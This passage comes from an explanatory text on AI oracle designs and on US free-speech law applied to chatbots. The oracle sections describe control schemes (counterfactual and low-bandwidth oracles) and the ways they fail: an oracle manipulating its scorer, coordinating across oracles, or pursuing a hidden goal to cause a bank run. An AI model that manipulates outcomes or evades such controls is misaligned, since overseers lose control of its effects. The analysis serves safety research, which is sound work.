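4. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system waits three months, compares the answer with the real price, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

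The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer. Suppose the bank has an 8% chance of a run when no forecast appears. During an erasure the chance stays at 8% whatever the oracle answers, because nobody sees a 97% forecast and starts the panic that would make it accurate. A forecast of 8% therefore has an expected squared error of 0.0736, and a forecast of 97% has one of 0.8657.

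Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) show why this works in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. A causal influence diagram has nodes for a system's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world, and arrows that show which affect which. For a question-answering system, the decision is the answer. The system may have an incentive to influence the world if a path of arrows leads from the world to the reward, and it has the ability to do so if a path leads from the answer to the world.

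| Setup | Arrows that pass through the world | Incentive to influence the world | Ability to influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | answer → world → reward | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | answer → world | No, because the reward is always zero | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, nobody reads the answer | world → reward | Yes | No |

An arrow also runs directly from the answer to the reward whenever the system checks the answer, but that path does not involve changing the world. The random choice ensures that the counterfactual oracle never has the incentive and the ability to influence the world at the same time.

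The conclusion depends on the causal diagram being accurate. If a technician finds the erased answers in a log and trades shares on them, the diagram again needs an arrow from the answer to the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system.

They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit if people did. The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, it predicted 6, and the company then made 7.8. A published forecast for that company would have been correct only at the fixed point, 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for reporting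 that number. Its published forecasts were therefore wrong, but it was not rewarded for influencing profits either.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a list. The designers write the list and leave out anything that might help the oracle escape. People read the answer and act on it, and the designers reward the oracle according to what happens. Each reward must depend on a single answer, so that the oracle gains nothing by spreading a dangerous message over several.

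A choice from ten options carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. A 6,000-character plan carries roughly 6,000 bits, at about one bit per character of English, so it is one of about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. A person can examine all ten options before the oracle sees them, but can't examine every possible plan.

A short list can still help with difficult questions. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a funder asks an oracle which of several research projects to support. The funder pays for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Like the manager who sometimes funds the worse project, the funder spends money on a project nobody recommended for the sake of comparison.

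People will be tempted to get around a limit on message length by combining answers. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Unless they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, even though the designers trust each half on its own.

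The list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the oracle may answer only yes or no when the newspaper asks whether the bank will suffer a run. If readers react to these answers as they did to the 97% and 5% forecasts, "yes" will be right 97% of the time and "no" 95% of the time. An oracle rewarded for being right will therefore answer "yes", and this one-bit answer is enough to cause the run.

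Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. This is sound advice, but following it requires first predicting how people will react to each answer, which is the hard part of the question about the bank.

### Where the two designs break down

A counterfactual oracle has to predict what people will do when they receive no answer from it, and they may well ask another oracle. Suppose a newspaper has two counterfactual oracles and prints the second one's forecast whenever the system erases the first one's. The first oracle is then rewarded for predicting what happens after readers see the second's forecast. If the second would answer 97%, the first should answer 97% too. If the newspaper also prints the first oracle's forecast whenever the second's is erased, each forecast can support the other, and the self-fulfilling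 run is possible again.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn that a second oracle must not be asked the same question after an erasure. One laboratory could enforce that rule, but it is much harder to enforce among newspaper readers with several companies' chatbots on their phones, since any of those chatbots could serve as the second oracle.

Counterfactual oracles also can't answer every kind of question. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment during an erasure so that the automatic system can score the answer. A forty-step plan is harder to score, because somebody has to carry it out to find out how well it works, and people can't do that without reading it. A program could carry out the hidden plan instead, but then the answer would affect the world.

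Erasures have to be fairly common for the oracle to learn from them. If a hospital asks one question a day and the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets fewer than four scored answers a year. More erasures would speed up learning but leave the hospital without an answer more often.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version that always shows users its answer. The oracle computes the answer using a model of an imaginary world in which people always see a blank screen, then displays it in the real world. Because real users never see a blank screen, the oracle has no direct evidence of how they would behave if they did. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. This version has the same problem with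 a second oracle.

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs control what an oracle can gain through its answers, but only the low-bandwidth oracle offers much protection if the model has acquired a goal other than its reward. A model whose goal was to make the bank fail might answer 97% regardless of how the system scored it. If it were restricted to a short list of answers, it could still choose the most harmful one, but it could not write a persuasive essay.

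### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

Heitzig has a more basic objection to counterfactual questions. Anyone who reads the answer knows that its premise, that nobody reads it, is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different situation from the one they are in.

This objection matters less for warnings. A manager who asks how long waits will be if the department changes nothing wants to hear about a future the department can avoid. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. The objection is much stronger for a newspaper that wants to tell its readers what will happen. The newspaper needs a fixed point, a prediction that stays true once published, and if there are several, something has to choose between them.

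Bengio and colleagues would leave this choice to the scaffold. Their predictor estimates what would happen if the system released each possible forecast. The scaffold then picks among the fixed points by written criteria, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. For the bank, it would pick 5%. As with their guardrail, the complete system would then select an answer for its effects.

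Heitzig would rather remove the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling answers, because picking one over another "is an act". In one example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle gave them. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical rule fixed in advance. The resulting chance of success must lie in the set, whichever part of it a reader chooses to believe.

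More than one set can satisfy this condition, so the designers must choose a rule. The smallest such set in the example includes 10% but leaves out 80% and 90%, because the start-up would have a 40% chance if the oracle gave no answer, and repeated forecasting starting from 40% drifts downwards. A more even-handed rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast and gives a range from 10% to 90%. The founder would learn little from so wide a range, except that her chances depend heavily on what people believe. In Heitzig's model, announcing this range leaves the start-up with a chance of about 41%, almost the same as the 40% it would have without an answer.

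## Speech and conduct in American law, and chatbots in court

American courts have been deciding for about a century when speech counts as conduct. The distinction matters because the First Amendment stops the government from abridging "the freedom of speech" but leaves it much freer to regulate what people do. For example, a city can require a license to drive a taxi but not to criticize the mayor.

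Judges apply this difference through levels of scrutiny, which determine how good a reason the government needs for a law. Most laws about conduct face rational-basis review, and nearly all of them pass, since a court upholds a law under this test if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. Laws that restrict speech because of its content usually face strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it seldom can. Whether a court thinks a law restricts speech or conduct therefore often settles the case.

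The Constitution doesn't protect every use of words. States can punish people who hire a killer, fix prices with a competitor or lie to a bank, even though they commit these crimes by talking or writing. But a rule that removed protection from any words that had effects would leave hardly any protected, since people usually speak in order to have an effect.

The First Amendment also limits lawsuits between private parties. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court reasoned that a court uses the power of the state when it awards damages for speech. A chatbot company can therefore raise free speech as a defense when a bereaved parent sues it.

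### From ice peddlers to expert advice

In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union of ice peddlers in Kansas City wanted wholesalers to stop selling to peddlers who had not joined. One company refused, so the union picketed it, and its sales fell by 85%. The agreement the union wanted was a crime under Missouri's antitrust law. The union argued that its pickets were only publicizing true facts about a labor dispute. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order against the picketing, reasoning that illegal conduct does not become legal just because people carry it out partly through language.

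The *Giboney* principle explains why a price-fixer can't use free speech as a defense, but it is dangerously broad because a legislature could define almost any speech it dislikes as part of an illegal course of conduct. Volokh, who also criticized Greenawalt's theory of situation-altering utterances, has objected to *Giboney* for this reason.

*United States v. O'Brien* (1968) concerned conduct that expressed an opinion. David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. The Court upheld his conviction because the government needed people to keep their cards, whatever message they meant to send by destroying them. Under the test the Court set out, a law may restrict expressive conduct if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more expression than it needs to. Congress had added the ban on destroying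 cards in 1965, when protesters were already burning them, but the Court declined to examine Congress's motives.

A year later, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Someone who argues that people should break the law next year is therefore usually safe from prosecution.

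*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is closer to an oracle's case because the speech was expert advice. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government has listed as terrorist organizations. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach one such group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the ban concerned conduct. The Court disagreed, because whether the group's teachers broke the law depended on what they said.

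The Court agreed with the project that its advice was speech and applied a stricter test, but still upheld the ban by six votes to three. The majority accepted the government's view that even peaceful advice could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. The ban covered advice given to the group or in coordination with it, if the advice passed on a specific skill or specialized knowledge. Anyone could still argue independently for the group's cause. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that the government had not shown that teaching people to petition the United Nations would help them commit violence.

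### A therapist who only talks

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to professional advice in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). A 2019 Colorado law forbids licensed counselors to practice conversion therapy on minors, meaning any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Counselors who do so may be fined or lose their licenses. The law permits counseling that offers acceptance and support, as well as help for someone undergoing gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, sued because she wanted to help some of her clients, by talking, to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies, as they wished. She did not challenge the ban on physical methods such as electric shocks.

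The lower courts saw the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so they applied rational-basis review and refused to block it. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed, 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that all Chiles does is speak, and that calling her words a treatment does not make them conduct.

Colorado argued that its law mostly dealt with conduct. Gorsuch replied that the same was true of the laws in *Holder* and in a 1971 case in which California convicted a man of disturbing the peace because of the slogan on his jacket. Courts must look at what the law restricts in the case before them.

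The opinion then sets out two questions for a government that says it is restricting speech only as part of regulating conduct:

- Does the law restrict the speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct? An offer to sell contraband is an example, since the offer is part of the crime. Gorsuch cited *Giboney* here, along with a brief by Volokh.
- Does the law restrict expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content? A ban on outdoor fires may stop a protester from burning a flag, because it would equally stop a gardener from burning leaves.

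If the answer to either question is yes, the law avoids strict scrutiny. For Colorado's law, both answers were no. Clients who try to change their attractions break no law, and Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give them the same advice, so Chiles's words were not part of a separate offense. The law also depended directly on what a counselor said, and even on which side the counselor took.

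Gorsuch also noted that the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. If states could ban any counseling that professionals considered substandard, he warned, courts in that period would probably have upheld a law that barred counselors from affirming a client's homosexuality.

The decision did not strike down Colorado's law. Howe (2026) explains in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* that the lower courts must now apply strict scrutiny, though the majority strongly hinted that the law would fail.

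The majority was more comfortable with malpractice suits. A patient who sues has to prove that a breach of professional duty caused an injury, and Gorsuch suggested that requiring this much proof may leave enough room for protected speech. Colorado could punish a counselor without showing that anyone had been hurt. This passage may matter more for chatbots than the holding does, because many people suing AI companies say a chatbot injured them or a relative.

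Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority because Colorado had allowed one view and banned its opposite. In her view, a law that banned only affirming therapy would be just as bad. But she thought a law that restricted what doctors and counselors say without favoring a side would raise "a different and more difficult question", and courts might not have to apply strict scrutiny to it. Many chatbot laws are likely to be of this kind. In 2025, for example, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, whatever view they express of the client's problem.

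### Treatment in words

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, accepted that Colorado had restricted speech but argued that the Court should ask what the state was trying to do. In her view, strict scrutiny should not apply if the state restricted some speech in the process of regulating medical treatment, even if the treatment consisted entirely of words. She reasoned that a state that may ban a harmful treatment does not lose that power because the harm comes "via speech instead of scalpel".

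Jackson's examples are difficult for the majority. A state may presumably forbid a doctor from encouraging a patient's suicide, or a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less. Both rules ban one view and permit the opposite. Jackson argued that medical standards always favor some views over others, because their purpose is to separate good care from bad.

Jackson's exception would cover only what a health professional says to a patient, within the professional's expertise and to treat the patient. Chiles could still promote conversion therapy in speeches and articles, and could even tell patients her general opinion of it. Jackson treated the consulting room differently because patients cannot sort through medical disputes for themselves. This reasoning is close to the intervening-choice test, which depends on whether the person who acts on an answer knew enough to decide freely.

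Gorsuch replied that teaching and protesting are activities too, so a government could use the same reasoning to silence teachers and protesters. That is a good argument against letting officials decide which advice counts as treatment. It is a much weaker argument that talk therapy is harmless, or that a client is in a good position to refuse it. Jackson's account is more useful to an AI developer, who wants to know how words could injure a user and can withhold them without a constitutional justification.

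People are already applying the decision to other kinds of advice. According to the Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar*, the group Children's Health Defense praised it while suing medical boards in California and Washington over policies aimed at doctors who spread misinformation about COVID. The American Psychological Association worried that the ruling would limit the regulation of therapy.

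### Instructions that help someone commit a crime

Chiles's clients wanted help with something lawful. The Supreme Court has never directly decided how far the First Amendment protects information that helps people commit crimes, so the leading cases come from lower courts.

In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. He had bought a manual for contract killers from the publisher Paladin. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. The trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg*, because the book did not incite imminent violence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court reversed that ruling. It held that *Brandenburg* protects people who advocate crime in the abstract, but that giving detailed instructions can amount to assisting a crime.

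The result depended heavily on a concession. To get an early ruling on the constitutional question, Paladin had agreed to let the court assume that the company intended criminals to use the book and knew they would. This removed what would normally be the hardest thing to prove. The judges thought a jury could also have inferred intent from the book's contents and marketing. But they accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes bar a suit against a publisher who merely knew, or could have foreseen, that someone might misuse its information.

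Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies, and presumably almost none of the buyers killed anyone. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided what the company had intended.

*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) concerned a law against advising, encouraging or assisting suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people he met on forums to end their lives. Two of them died. The state argued that his messages, like the picketing in *Giboney*, were integral to criminal conduct. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this argument because suicide itself was not a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned the same way about Chiles's clients twelve years later.

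The Minnesota judges then applied strict scrutiny to each part of the law. They struck down the bans on advising and encouraging, which could have covered someone who defended a right to die or told a dying relative they supported the decision. They kept the ban on assisting, which they interpreted as enabling a particular person to end their life. The help must have a direct causal connection to the death, but words alone can be enough. They sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Melchert-Dinkel had given such help.

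In a 2005 article, *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh tried to find a general rule. He defined crime-facilitating speech as any communication that makes it easier or safer for somebody to commit a crime, whether or not the speaker intends this. The definition is deliberately wide and covers a chemistry textbook, a newspaper report on a bank's weak security and a friend's advice on avoiding the police.

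Most of this speech also has lawful uses, and Volokh was skeptical of using intent to decide which cases are acceptable. A page is just as useful to a burglar whatever the publisher's reason for printing it. Juries might guess at a publisher's intent from its politics, and a cautious publisher might leave out useful information for fear that a jury would guess wrongly.

Volokh would instead allow restrictions when the speaker tells a particular person, or a few people, something the speaker knows they are likely to use for a crime, or when the information has almost no lawful use. He would also consider restricting information that could cause extraordinary harm, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons, even if it has some legitimate uses.

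Under this approach, the hospital could publish the table of hours when its wards are short of staff, because managers and patients have good reasons to want it. An employee who gave the same table to a friend planning to rob the drug cupboard would not be protected, because the employee would know about the friend's plan.

A chatbot is hard to place in this scheme. It reaches as many people as a publisher, but it writes each answer for one person, who may have told it a lot about their plans. Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot about hospital security, and one in a million is planning a theft. The developer can be almost certain that it is helping a few thieves, but it has no reason to suspect any particular user. If one user tells the chatbot that they intend to steal drugs, the case is much more like that of the employee and the friend, except that no human has heard the statement.

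### The *Garcia* ruling and whether output is speech

All these cases involved human speakers. The first prominent test for chatbots was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots, including one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company that ran the chatbots, along with Google, which she said had helped develop the technology. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists wrongful death and product liability among her claims. She criticized the product's design as well as its words. For example, Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that a memory feature builds a psychiatric profile of a child.

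The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, pointing out that courts had long rejected similar claims against other media, such as video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. The Free Speech Center reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she found that users have a right to receive the output and that the company could assert this right for them.

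*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, finds the combination strange because the company was not itself a listener and had not clearly claimed to be the publisher. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes the ruling for leaving open the possibility that a chatbot's comments and answers might not be speech. The free-speech organization FIRE thought the judge's analysis was cursory. Its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) therefore supported the company's request for an early appeal. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

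People who think chatbot output is speech can argue that readers' interests justify protecting it even if there is no speaker behind it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad, relying on the rights of the Americans who would have received the mail rather than those of the foreign senders. If readers' interests are enough, a state that banned chatbots from criticizing its governor would violate the First Amendment even if no one had chosen the chatbot's words. It would be odd if a government could censor a popular source of information simply because a machine wrote it.

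The First Amendment has mainly protected people's choices about what to say. A developer chooses the training data and the general style of the answers, but usually doesn't know what the model will write in a particular conversation. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that if a company hands decisions about content to an AI, those decisions might be less connected to any human's freedom of expression. A company that calls a chatbot's answers its own speech may also find it harder to avoid responsibility for them.

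Whether a court must decide if a chatbot's output is speech may depend on the claim. Conway allowed product-liability claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is a defect whatever the chatbot says. A chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager is much harder to call a defect without objecting to what the words mean. Courts may therefore be able to avoid the speech question in many cases, but they will have trouble avoiding it in all of them.

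### Lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that the student accused of the attack has pleaded not guilty. He had used ChatGPT beforehand. In May 2026 the widow of one of the victims sued OpenAI in federal court, arguing that the company should have built ChatGPT to alert somebody when police might need to investigate a planned attack. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

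*Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), published in Reason, reports OpenAI's public defense. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage illegal activity. The claim about encouragement is relevant to incitement, and the claim about availability is relevant to uplift, since it implies that the accused could have learned the same things without ChatGPT. Reason adds that someone who feared a shooting might ask similar questions. This argument is good for any single question but weaker for a whole conversation, where each question may change what the others suggest.

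In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The widow replied in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling on the motion.

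The claim about alerts avoids part of the speech problem because it concerns OpenAI's failure to warn anyone, not what ChatGPT told the user. American law usually imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, with exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), for example, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. OpenAI can reply that it is not a therapist and that no employee was treating the user. The widow's case is easier to make if courts expect a company to notice what its automated systems could have detected.

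State governments have mostly chosen a different approach. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. This charge may succeed even if every word a chatbot writes is protected speech, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Private plaintiffs have also filed more than a dozen suits in California's state courts, which have consolidated many of them.

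Florida had filed its own civil suit on June 1. OpenAI's side moved it to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

### Who could have intended the crime

Florida is also considering criminal charges, which would normally require proof of a guilty state of mind. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the accused student's chat logs. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), cites Florida law, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

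That comparison leaves out intent. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, a helper must have consciously intended the crime to take place and done or said something intended to help bring it about. A librarian who answers a murderer's questions without suspecting anything is not guilty of murder. A person in ChatGPT's position would be guilty only if they understood the plan and wanted it to succeed, or at least meant their answers to help.

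The model itself is unlikely to have this intent. It is not a person under the law, and philosophers still disagree about whether it can mean anything by what it writes. Its training may have favored answers that please users, but that is very different from intending a particular murder.

OpenAI's employees can have intentions, but the attorney general's announcement doesn't identify anyone who read the conversations before the attack. Courts usually judge a company's guilt by what its employees did and thought. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Courts have been much less willing to combine different employees' thoughts into an intention that none of them had.

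The investigators seem to be looking for evidence about people in the company. They subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and its rules for reporting possible crimes to the police. They also asked for organizational charts from three dates and a list of employees working on ChatGPT. These documents could show that managers knew about a danger and neglected it, which would help a negligence suit considerably but would not show that anyone wanted a shooting to happen.

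A prosecutor might try to use the argument from *Rice*. Paladin did not know the man who bought its manual, yet the court accepted that Paladin could have intended to help murderers as a class. However, Paladin sold a manual for killers and conceded the intent, while OpenAI sells a general-purpose assistant and says that it did not promote harm. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is probably a better precedent for OpenAI. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group's supporters use their services. Liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack, not just knowledge that terrorists were among the users.

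The comparison with Twitter is imperfect because Twitter distributed messages its users wrote, while ChatGPT composes its own answers. A jury may see composing an answer as more active help, but that still wouldn't show who intended the help to serve a crime.

In September, Uthmeier said he would seek a new law imposing criminal penalties on technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). If such a law required no guilty intent, it would make prosecutions much easier, but companies would have a strong First Amendment objection. They could argue that it would lead them to suppress lawful information to avoid prosecution for what a few users might do.

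### Legal blame and the danger of an answer

Some of these legal distinctions can help a developer decide what an oracle should answer. The Minnesota court separated general discussion from help that enables a particular person to act, and Volokh considered what the speaker knows about the listener. An oracle could apply both by discussing a dangerous subject in general terms and giving less detail to a user who has revealed a plan to hurt someone. It is also sensible for a developer to treat extraordinary harms separately, as Volokh did, because a rule that is tolerable for burglary may not be tolerable for biological weapons.

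Other parts of the doctrine would be poor guides to risk. Under *Brandenburg*, a speaker is normally protected if the harm is not imminent, but a developer has to worry just as much about an attack that takes a year to prepare. Intent matters to a jury, but a lack of harmful intent would not have protected the patient who died after the oracle's advice about Saturday night.

Lawsuits can also miss a danger spread over many people. Suppose a type of crime happens 100 times a year, and a chatbot's answers raise this to 110. If nobody can tell which ten crimes are extra, each victim can show only about a 9% chance that the chatbot made the difference. Civil courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 110 victims could lose, although a safety assessment would still have to count the ten extra crimes.

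The First Amendment limits the government, so it does not require a private developer to let its model answer anything. OpenAI could refuse questions about a subject even if a law forbidding those answers would be unconstitutional. If a regulator bans answers because of their content, the ban may have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and it would be especially hard to defend if it allowed one viewpoint and forbade another.

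A state would probably have an easier time with rules about what software does with an answer than with rules about the answer itself. For example, it could require a hospital to get a senior nurse's approval before any program changes the staff rota. That rule would apply whatever the AI system had written, much as a ban on outdoor fires applies whatever people are burning.

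## Legal rules that ask whether the recipient decides

Requiring a senior nurse to approve every change to the rota protects patients only if the nurse actually decides whether to approve each one. Several rules in American and European law already depend on a similar condition. In *Rice*, the judges focused mainly on what the manual's publisher had intended. Under the rules below, judges and regulators look instead at what the recipient does with an output, or at least at what the seller expects the recipient to do.

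### Customers told to follow the signals

In 1989 AVCO began selling Recurrence, a system for trading currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency later at an agreed price. Customers ran the later versions on a computer with live market prices, and the program generated signals to buy or sell. AVCO advertised that Recurrence had turned $10,000 into $544,704, but that figure came from a simulation, and people who traded on the signals lost substantial amounts.

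The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, sued AVCO and its owner, Anthony Vartuli. The fraud charges were fairly simple because they concerned misleading advertisements. The charge that AVCO had failed to register as a trading advisor was harder. If the signals were speech, the registration rule required AVCO to get the government's permission to speak, and courts presume that such requirements are unconstitutional.

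In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the trading signals from AVCO's Recurrence program, as AVCO sold them, were not protected speech. AVCO had told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and had advertised that a successful user needed a "lack of ego". The judges wrote that the customer "was to be an automaton, mechanically following Recurrence's commands", and that the signals were supposed to produce trades "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". They cited Greenawalt's argument that the reasons for protecting speech cover only some uses of language, and they saw no relevant difference between Recurrence and a program that placed the trades electronically.

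In the following-probability model's terms, the judges treated *f* as 1, although they knew the real figure was lower. They accepted that some customers doubtless used the signals only as advice, and that the signals might be protected speech for those customers. AVCO had complained that the CFTC's evidence about Recurrence's results included people who had not followed the system.

The ruling therefore rests on the kind of customer AVCO advertised for, not on a measurement of what customers did. Advertisements are weak evidence about risk, though they may be a fair way to decide whether a seller should register. A developer can quickly add "for information only" to an advertisement, and people who already trust the product will keep following it.

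The trial court had forbidden AVCO and Vartuli to act as trading advisors unless they registered. The appeals court sent that order back to be narrowed to automatic trading systems, which left open whether AVCO could publish a similar program as market commentary. It also warned against applying its reasoning to every instruction, such as a diner's to a waiter or a doctor's to a patient.

### A recipe and a program

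A year later the same court narrowed the ruling further in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program called DeCSS that unlocks DVDs so people can copy the films. Eight film studios sued under a law against tools that bypass copy protection.

The judges held that computer code can be speech, because programmers read one another's code and learn from it. They explained that *Vartuli* had depended on how AVCO marketed Recurrence and meant people to use it. That case concerned a program's messages to its user and to the computer, not what one programmer might tell another by showing the code.

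The judges still upheld the order against Corley. They contrasted a program with a recipe, which produces nothing until someone understands it, decides to cook and does the cooking. A program may need only a click, and the judges did not think that such a small human step made DeCSS pure speech. Because the order concerned what DeCSS made computers do, not what it taught readers, they applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny.

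The distinction between the hospital's plan and its script is sensible, but it may overstate how much judgment people use when they follow a recipe. A manager who works through forty steps because the oracle listed them does much more work than one who presses a key, but perhaps uses no more judgment.

### Publishing to everyone and advising one client

In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to stop Christopher Lowe from publishing an investment newsletter after he had lost his registration as an investment adviser because of criminal misconduct. The Supreme Court avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. It held that Lowe did not have to register as long as his communications with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal" and did not develop into the kind of relationship an adviser has with a client.

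Justice Byron White would have decided the constitutional question. He thought the government may license a professional who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment for that client. Without such a relationship, he wrote, a licensing rule restricts speaking or publishing, and the First Amendment applies.

In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied White's distinction to publishers of books, newsletters and software about futures trading. One program gave the same output to everyone who entered the same prices and settings, and took no information about a user's savings or attitude to risk. Some publications recommended specific trades, but the publishers never dealt with customers individually or traded for them, and customers decided whether and how to use the advice. Judge Ricardo Urbina ruled that the CFTC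 could not constitutionally require these publishers to register.

Urbina distinguished AVCO because it had also offered advice by telephone and a list of brokers who would trade for its customers. He added that trading advisors who manage money rarely advise their clients. They usually make the trades themselves, and a client generally finds out from the next account statement.

The government largely gave up on licensing the publishers. The CFTC (2000) told the Supreme Court, in a brief about another seller of trading software, that it had since exempted publishers like those in *Taucher* from registration and that the exemption would probably cover this seller too. It continued to pursue the seller for fraud because the advertised profits had again come from simulations. The eight states suing OpenAI have taken a similar approach.

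Personal advice is an imperfect sign that the recipient has stopped deciding. An adviser who knows a client well may explain the options and let the client choose. Recurrence had no information about its customers, yet AVCO wanted them to give up the choice entirely.

A chatbot is hard to place on either side of White's line. Its developer offers the same model to everyone, as the publishers in *Taucher* did, but the chatbot fits its answers to what users tell it about their debts and illnesses. No human adviser is exercising judgment for the user, although the user may feel that somebody is. The line is also less secure since *Chiles*, in which the Supreme Court treated a counselor's advice to individual clients as speech.

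### When a credit score is the decision

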